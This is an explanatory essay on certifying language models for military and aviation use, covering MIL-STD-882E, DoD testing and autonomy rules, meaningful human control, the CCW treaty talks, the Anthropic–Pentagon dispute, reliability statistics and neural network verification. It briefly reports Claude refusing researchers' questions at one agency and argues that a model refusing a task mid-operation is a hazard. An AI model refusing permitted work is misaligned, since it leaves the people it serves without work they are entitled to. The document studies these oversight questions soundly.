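The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), covers "mishaps", events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, lists AI, autonomy and autonomous weapons among the hazard sources that programmes must assess under the standard.

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers assess hardware risk by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware, according to LDRA, which sells software testing tools. The human's role is therefore one of the two inputs, whereas civil certification accounts for it through an assumption about how the crew will respond.

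Mishaps are graded by severity into four categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause death or permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps cause lesser injuries and losses. A single death is enough for the catastrophic grade, whereas civil rules reserve that term for many deaths.

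The table gives the software criticality index for each combination, with 1 the most demanding.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware, with no way to detect an error and step in before the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
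| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or device must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions; several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety-related information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

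Index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed the classification. At index 4, the programme must run safety-specific tests. At index 3, these tests must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, breaks this work into tasks.

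### Where a language model falls in the matrix

Suppose a battle manager uses a language model to route aircraft around an area where friendly artillery is firing. A wrong route could send a crew through the shellfire, so the severity is catastrophic. The classifications below are illustrative, because a real safety team would know more about the other safeguards.

| What the model does | Likely category | Index |
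|---|---|---|
| Finds the page of the day's airspace plan that covers the area | 4 | 3 |
| Recommends a route, which the battle manager checks against a separate display and radios to the crew | 3 | 2 |
| Recommends a route that the battle manager has to pass on at once, with no other safeguard | 2 | 1 |
| Sends the route to an uncrewed aircraft while the battle manager supervises and has time to cancel | 2 | 1 |
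| Sends the route with no time for anyone to cancel | 1 | 1 |

A model that only recommends can therefore end up in the same category as one that acts. The second row differs from the third in whether anything independent of the model can stop a bad route from leading into the shellfire, and whether there is time for it to work. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazard, so an approval button alone does not put the model there. A battle manager who knows about the artillery only from the model's summary is not independent of the model.

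Human supervision also reduces the required work less than one might expect. For a catastrophic mishap, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1, so a programme that puts a human on the loop must do all the work of one that leaves the human out. Even the page-finder needs in-depth safety testing. Under the civil rules, credit for the pilot's check can reduce a developer's work much more.

Index 1 calls for analysis of the code, which is not possible for a language model for the same reason that civil traceability is not. Civil authorities would refuse approval at that point. Under MIL-STD-882E, if a programme leaves the index 1 tasks incomplete, the remaining risk counts as high, but the service can still field the system if a sufficiently senior acquisition official accepts that risk in writing and the users' representative agrees. When no analysis supports a lower figure, analysts commonly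 give software failure a probability of 1 in the fault tree, so the risk is at least recorded, but the standard leaves the decision to officials who also want the capability.

### What testers have to do

Safety tests are only one part of a military test programme. In the United States, developmental testers check whether a system meets its specification, and operational testers then have typical users operate it under realistic conditions. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational and live-fire testing of AI, and in February 2025 it issued a guidebook on developmental testing of AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has also published frameworks that divide the work into tests of the model, its integration into the larger system, the human and the system together, and the whole system in operation.

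For the routing assistant, a model test would measure how often its routes cross a danger area on a fixed set of problems. An integration test might find that artillery updates reach the model two minutes late. A human-system test would mix bad routes with good ones and count how many of the bad ones the battle managers stop. An operational test would do the same in an exercise with jammed radios and tired people. Only the human-system and operational tests address whether the person's approval is an effective safeguard, and they cost the most.

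US law supports the demand for testing with real users, because an assessment of a major weapons programme based only on computer modelling and simulation does not count as operational testing. But a licence for a general-purpose model on an existing network may never become a major programme, so the rule may not cover it. Testing capacity has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive.

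Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before it enters operational use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in litigation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer. Testers give the model prompts that mimic real applications and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The deployed model is static, so it does not change after testing as a system that keeps learning could. The tests do not establish how an officer behaves when the model's answer is wrong.

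The Pentagon is stricter about language models that write software for mission systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, under which AI-written code counts as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-made change to safety-critical functions, and developers remain accountable for it. A code reviewer usually has hours and can run tests, which the battle manager cannot do.

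The United Kingdom deals with safety and ethics in separate rules. Its safety standard for defence systems, Defence Standard 00-056, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI, adds duties that apply from planning to disposal. It implements five principles from a 2022 policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Defence organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams assess ethical risk and refer the more serious cases upwards.

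Two of the principles go further than MIL-STD-882E on the human's role. Under "responsibility", the ministry has to define how people will control a system throughout its life. Under "understanding", the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their task, and designers have to provide for this. JSP 936 does not specify how many seconds a decision needs or what share of errors an operator should catch. A project team has to propose these figures, and a reviewer has to be willing to reject them.

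### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main US rule on control over force is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Judgment" is a looser requirement than control of each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions. A commander exercises judgment by switching on a ship's defensive gun when missiles threaten, knowing what it will fire at, even though nobody approves the individual shots. US diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons and situations.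 The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop for every engagement, although press reports and officials sometimes suggest that it does.

It does require developers to verify and validate hardware and software and to test the weapon realistically, including against an adaptive enemy. After a change, they must test again to show that safety features still work. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input. Most autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

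A language model that suggests targets will usually not need that senior review. A planning tool in a headquarters may not be part of a weapon system at all. If the model is part of one, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review as long as an operator keeps control over the choice of targets. The definition of semi-autonomous expressly allows software to identify, cue and prioritise targets. An approval step therefore reduces the scrutiny a system receives, and the directive has no measure of how much control the approving officer really has.

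The current edition replaced the 2012 one in January 2023 and appears to still be in force. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still arguing in July that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets in April 2026 but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the document. A new chapter describes present practice as human in the loop, meaning that a human initiates actions. It anticipates human-on-the-loop systems, in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas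 and a need for ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If so, current practice is stricter than the directive requires, and commanders could relax it without changing the directive.

### Meaningful human control

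Critics of autonomous weapons wanted a stronger standard than "appropriate judgment". The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Writing for the organisation in 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes began from two premises. The first was that a machine applying force with no human control is widely considered unacceptable. The second was that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control.

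From these they derived several elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. People must be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody has to be accountable. Article 36 applies these elements to each individual attack, so a commander's general approval at the start of a campaign would not be enough.

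Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the phrase a more exact meaning in a 2018 paper. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and the process behind it is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for systems made up of people and machines:

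- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If a reason not to attack appears, the system's behaviour should change.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person involved in design or use who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

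Neither condition includes an approval step. A weapon that fires by itself could meet both, for instance in a stretch of open sea where only incoming missiles match its settings and the commander knows its limits. Some campaigners dislike this implication because it allows meaningful control with nobody present at the moment of attack. A system can also fail both conditions even though a person approves every attack, and this is the implication that matters for language models.

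### Ten seconds for a target list

Suppose a model reads intelligence reports and lists 20 buildings to strike, with a short justification for each. An officer approves the whole list in ten seconds, or half a second per building. If properly checking one building takes two minutes, checking all 20 takes 40 minutes.

Tracking requires the system to respond to relevant reasons, such as a new report indicating that families have moved into one of the targeted buildings. If the model has processed the report and its developers built it to remove such targets, the system responds to that reason without any contribution from the officer. If the model missed the report, the officer would have to notice the error, but ten seconds is enough to glance at one or two entries at most. If one of 20 entries is bad and the officer has time to check one at random, the chance of finding it is 5%.

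A test programme can measure part of this by planting wrong targets among right ones and recording how often officers reject each kind. In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Officers in a hurry reject 5% of the wrong targets and, out of general caution, 5% of the right ones too. That leaves an average of 47.5 wrong targets out of 950, which is still 5%, so their review has shortened the list without making it more accurate. If officers with more time reject 80% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones, 10 wrong targets remain out of 912.5, or about 1.1%. A bad result would show that the approval does not do what people claim it does, though a good result would not prove that the system responds to every relevant reason.

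The officer knows that the approval carries their name and that others will hold them responsible, but probably doesn't know how often the model misreads a report or why this building is on the list. They therefore meet only half of the tracing condition. Someone further up might meet both halves, such as a commander who has seen the test results, knows the error rate and set the pace. That commander would then answer for a wrong strike. But if the commander assumed that the officer was checking, and the officer assumed that someone had tested the model, the outcome can't be traced to anyone. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", since they absorb the blame for a system they could hardly influence.

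Ten seconds for an approval can be defended if analysts have already spent hours on each building, lawyers have reviewed the risk to civilians and the officer has read the file. The approval is then a formality, and control lies in the earlier work. Ten seconds may also be all the time there is against an incoming missile. Both defences require evidence that the earlier steps were sound. If the model has also taken over the analysts' work, nobody has done that work and the first defence fails. Lack of time is rarely a reason to approve a strike on a building in ten seconds, because buildings do not move.

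The law of armed conflict also requires parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, according to the summary in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Whether expected civilian harm is disproportionate depends on the military advantage of that particular attack, so an officer who hasn't read the justification cannot weigh one against the other.

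### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Before the conference, the group had agreed on elements of a possible text but not on its legal nature.

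UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the conference had missed an opportunity. It pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

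Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules within a relatively short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

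Supporters of a treaty argue that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain such weapons. Existing law applies to these weapons but leaves each army to judge how much human control is enough.

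US delegations have long replied that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, that a fixed rule would ignore the differences between them, and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. A treaty also constrains only those who obey it, and compliance would be harder to check than with missiles, which inspectors can count, because a software update can remove the approval step from a drone overnight. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either, yet armies have largely kept to it.

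For language models, much depends on how a treaty defines the weapons it covers. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The officer with the target list does intervene, though only for ten seconds. A treaty that bans only weapons with no human involvement would not cover that practice, but one that sets a standard for human control might. The UK's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", could be read as permitting the practice or prohibiting it.

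### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A company can also limit military use through its contracts. Anthropic has supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

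In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

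The government's case is stronger than the language of those announcements suggests. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not Anthropic's executives, answer for military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical product. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, is quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* as saying that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon phone them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That arrangement would work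 poorly in a battle, and a model that refuses a task at the wrong moment is also a safety hazard.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei wrote that the limits came from how the models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He argued that existing law does not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon makes the military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. But a contract is a weak form of control, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, can't alter or shut down a deployed model, and has no technical means of enforcing the terms. A refusal may also just move the work to another company; OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not cover the ten-second approval, since an officer who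 approves a list keeps a human in the loop.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the procurement statute that Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

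The Pentagon had also acted under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Challenges under that law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, and that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again. The majority also found that the designation resulted from the refused contract term, not from Anthropic's public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge would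 have required malicious intent under this law too.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted from its past record, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably agree. For now, only one of the two designations is in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat that one as binding, which means the Pentagon can make them remove Claude from the work they do for it.

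Amodei's claim about reliability had little effect on either result. Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, and the government later conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judges did not have to decide how reliable a language model must be before it takes part in the use of force, or how to measure that reliability.

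## What mathematics and failure counts can establish

The most direct way to measure a system's reliability is to run it many times and count the failures. A series of runs without a failure limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but does not prove that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer asks a model n questions, each with the same unknown probability p of a wrong answer, and finds no wrong answers. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

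(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 answers without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000. If one of the n answers is a failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. A system with a constant failure rate λ runs for T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ. To support the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure condition, a test has to run for about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure. The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic condition takes a hundred times as long.

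In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical requirements often lie at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate.

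### Counting questions instead of hours

These figures assume that testing runs no faster than use. A flight-control program takes in new data many times a second throughout the flight, so it has no idle time for testers to skip. A cockpit adviser is idle most of the time, so testers can ask it one question after another without the waits. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one that receives an input once a day needs about 16 months.

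If crews consult an adviser once every ten flight hours, a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour allows one failure in a million answers. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires 3 million answers without a failure. The last column below assumes that an expert takes two minutes to judge each answer.

| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours | Years on one machine in real time | Questions, at one per ten hours | Expert time |
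|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 | 3 million | 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 | 300 million | 10 million hours |

A few dozen computers could generate 3 million answers within weeks, but judging them would take one expert more than 50 years of full-time work. Butler and Finelli anticipated this problem when they noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A second model could judge the answers faster, but the failure count would then omit any error that model missed.

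The major target looks more reachable because a company could pay for the 1,000 hours of expert time, but the model would still have to answer 30,000 questions without a mistake. If it is wrong once in a few hundred answers, testers will find errors within days, and further testing won't show that it meets the target.

### When the count is valid

The rule of three holds only if the test questions resemble those in service. If 1% of real questions concern emergencies, a representative set of 30,000 contains about 300 of them. If the model makes no errors on the whole set, its overall error rate is bounded at one in 10,000, but its error rate in emergencies could still be as high as about 1%. Testers can add more emergencies, but they have to guess how frightened crews will word their questions, and the bound does not cover wordings they did not imagine. A supplier may also point to billions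 of questions that its model has answered for the public, but public use is not evidence of how the model handles engine warnings, and nobody checked most of the answers.

The system must also stay the same, including more than just the model's weights. Changing the standing instructions, the manuals, the search software or the number format used to store the weights can change the answers. Strictly, the count starts again after each change. A developer may have good engineering reasons to think that a new page about cabin lighting does not affect advice about oil pressure, but the failure count does not support that conclusion.

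Reliability growth models use the errors developers find and correct, fitting a curve to the failure rate after each repair and extending it to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years. This method is even less suitable for a language model, because retraining it to correct one answer changes weights that also affect others.

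Standards are also cautious about such models. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The paper also notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

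### What Reluplex proved

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers have long proved properties of ordinary programs, and since 2017 they have been able to do the same for small neural networks of practical interest.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers first stored its steering advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified avionics, then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that took up less than 3 MB in total. Each network takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks could still give a wrong answer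 for inputs between the tested ones.

The networks consist of weighted sums followed by a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once it is fixed which of the two each ReLU does, the network becomes a set of linear equations that the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve. But each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by letting some ReLUs temporarily hold values that break this rule, repairing them as it searches, and splitting the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs to settle the rest.

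For each property, the program searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for the entire stated range of inputs. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

- On 42 networks, they proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within the conditions they set.
- They proved on one network that it advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left.
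- On 41 of 45 networks, they proved a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Four networks ran out of time, and this property took more than four days of computing in total.
- They found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, an error that the developers planned to correct by retraining.

In another case, 35 networks violated a property, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The property had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. The requirement was wrong, and only people who understood collision avoidance could notice that. Katz and colleagues also did not prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move.

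### Proofs by 2026

Research teams compare their verification tools in an annual competition, which runs the tools on hardware of equal cost and uses standard formats for networks and properties (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the July 2026 round still included the ACAS Xu networks. Some of those networks' properties originally took days to check. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each, but they chose that limit to fit all 186 cases into six hours and do not assume that every tool will finish.

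Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the 2026 contest, which labels photographs, has 138 million, a large increase in nine years. Tools try to prove that its label stays the same when certain pixels change, from a single pixel to all of them. However, a network's presence in the contest doesn't mean that any tool has proved much about it.

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The contest's main transformer test uses two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Its designers kept them small and simplified their internal arithmetic, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another test includes transformer-based image generators in a set of networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

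One test, safeNLP, does involve language. A language model turns sentences into points in a 30-dimensional space, and a separate network of about 4,000 parameters sorts the points into two classes, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box around their points, and use verification tools to try to prove that the small network puts everything inside the box into the right class. A cockpit system could use such a filter to recognise questions that it should refuse. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that placed the points, and the point for a pilot's wording may fall outside the box.

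Rounding is a problem for all these proofs. Most tools reason about exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. Katz and colleagues had already warned that they could not guarantee their own program's results because it also rounds numbers. In 2026, the organisers tightened their checks on claimed counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that different software can still give different results for cases very close to a boundary.

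### Why language models are out of reach

Qwen3-235B, an open language model, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Faster tools may narrow that gap, but the number of possible inputs is harder to overcome. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. Proof becomes practical when engineers can describe the permitted inputs by a compact rule, such as a fixed sentence pattern, but pilots could then no longer ask questions freely.

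Developers can also train a network so that small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output, and use that limit to prove properties of the network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* describes this as a poor tradeoff for transformers, because the limit makes the model less accurate and the guarantees cover only tiny changes to the input.

Even with unlimited computing power, the prover would need a formal statement of what to prove. For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles and distances, and "never clear of conflict" as a comparison of scores. For the engine warning, a developer might start with "never recommend shutting down the healthy engine". That requires a rule for deciding whether any given text recommends a shutdown. "Secure number one" recommends one, and "the right engine's low reading is probably a sensor fault"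 could lead a crew to the same mistake without mentioning a shutdown. The rule would also have to cover missing steps, steps in the wrong order, and an airport that is open but has bad weather.

Language models can translate plain requirements into formal ones, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that these translations are usually well formed but often mean the wrong thing. Verification built on them can therefore give false assurance. Models are getting much better at writing proofs, and a simple checking program can reject any proof that does not follow. However, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the statement being proved. We may also never have a complete statement of what a neural network should do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if we had one,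 we would probably not need the network.

### Why the same question can get different answers

At a temperature of zero, a language model should always give the same answer to the same question, but in practice it often does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported asking Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

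The cause is rounding, combined with the way servers batch requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software changes the order of additions with the size of the batch because that is faster. The scores for one user's question therefore depend slightly on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may then differ.

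Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected operations to add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

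An onboard computer that answers one question at a time would avoid most of the variation caused by shared load. Results can still differ between hardware types and software versions, so answers a developer has checked in a data centre may not match those in the aircraft. The developer would have to repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer.

Repeatability helps investigators reproduce an error and lets developers see exactly which answers a software update has changed. But a repeatable model can still be wrong, and if it names the wrong engine in reply to a certain question, it will do so for every crew that asks that question. Asking a fully repeatable model the same question 1,000 times counts as only one trial for the rule of three.

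### How long an answer can take

Advice that arrives after the crew has had to act is useless. For conventional avionics, engineers determine a worst-case execution time, which is an upper limit on how long the program can take on its intended processor. They cannot simply use the longest time seen in tests, because an untested combination of events may take longer.

A language model's running time is fairly predictable, because the model does roughly the same work for each token and the developer can cap the number of tokens. Suppose the weights occupy 8 GB and the onboard computer can read 100 GB of memory per second. If the computer has to read all the weights for each token, a token takes at least 0.08 seconds and an answer of 250 tokens at least 20 seconds. Reading the question and the manual pages takes extra time, as does any search or tool call, and the work per token grows as the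 text gets longer. A cap of 50 tokens lowers the minimum to 4 seconds but may cut off a checklist halfway through.

To turn this estimate into a guaranteed maximum, engineers need hardware with predictable timing. Most processors that run language models share memory between tasks, which makes such a guarantee difficult. In a mailing-list discussion about software in general, Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, accepted that some processor designs allow no guarantee, but argued that engineers should then choose a predictable design instead of relying on statistics. Broster, of Rapita Systems, argued in the same discussion that for some software, engineers can reliably calculate the probability of a missed deadline, and that this probability can be well below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

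Nobody appears to have published either kind of limit for a language model on certified aircraft hardware. A developer could instead count late answers. Finding none in 30,000 answers would put the rate of late answers below about one in 10,000. That may be enough for a model that only advises, if the crew has a firm time after which they stop waiting and open the printed checklist. The developer then has to show that crews do stop waiting.

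### What a human check adds

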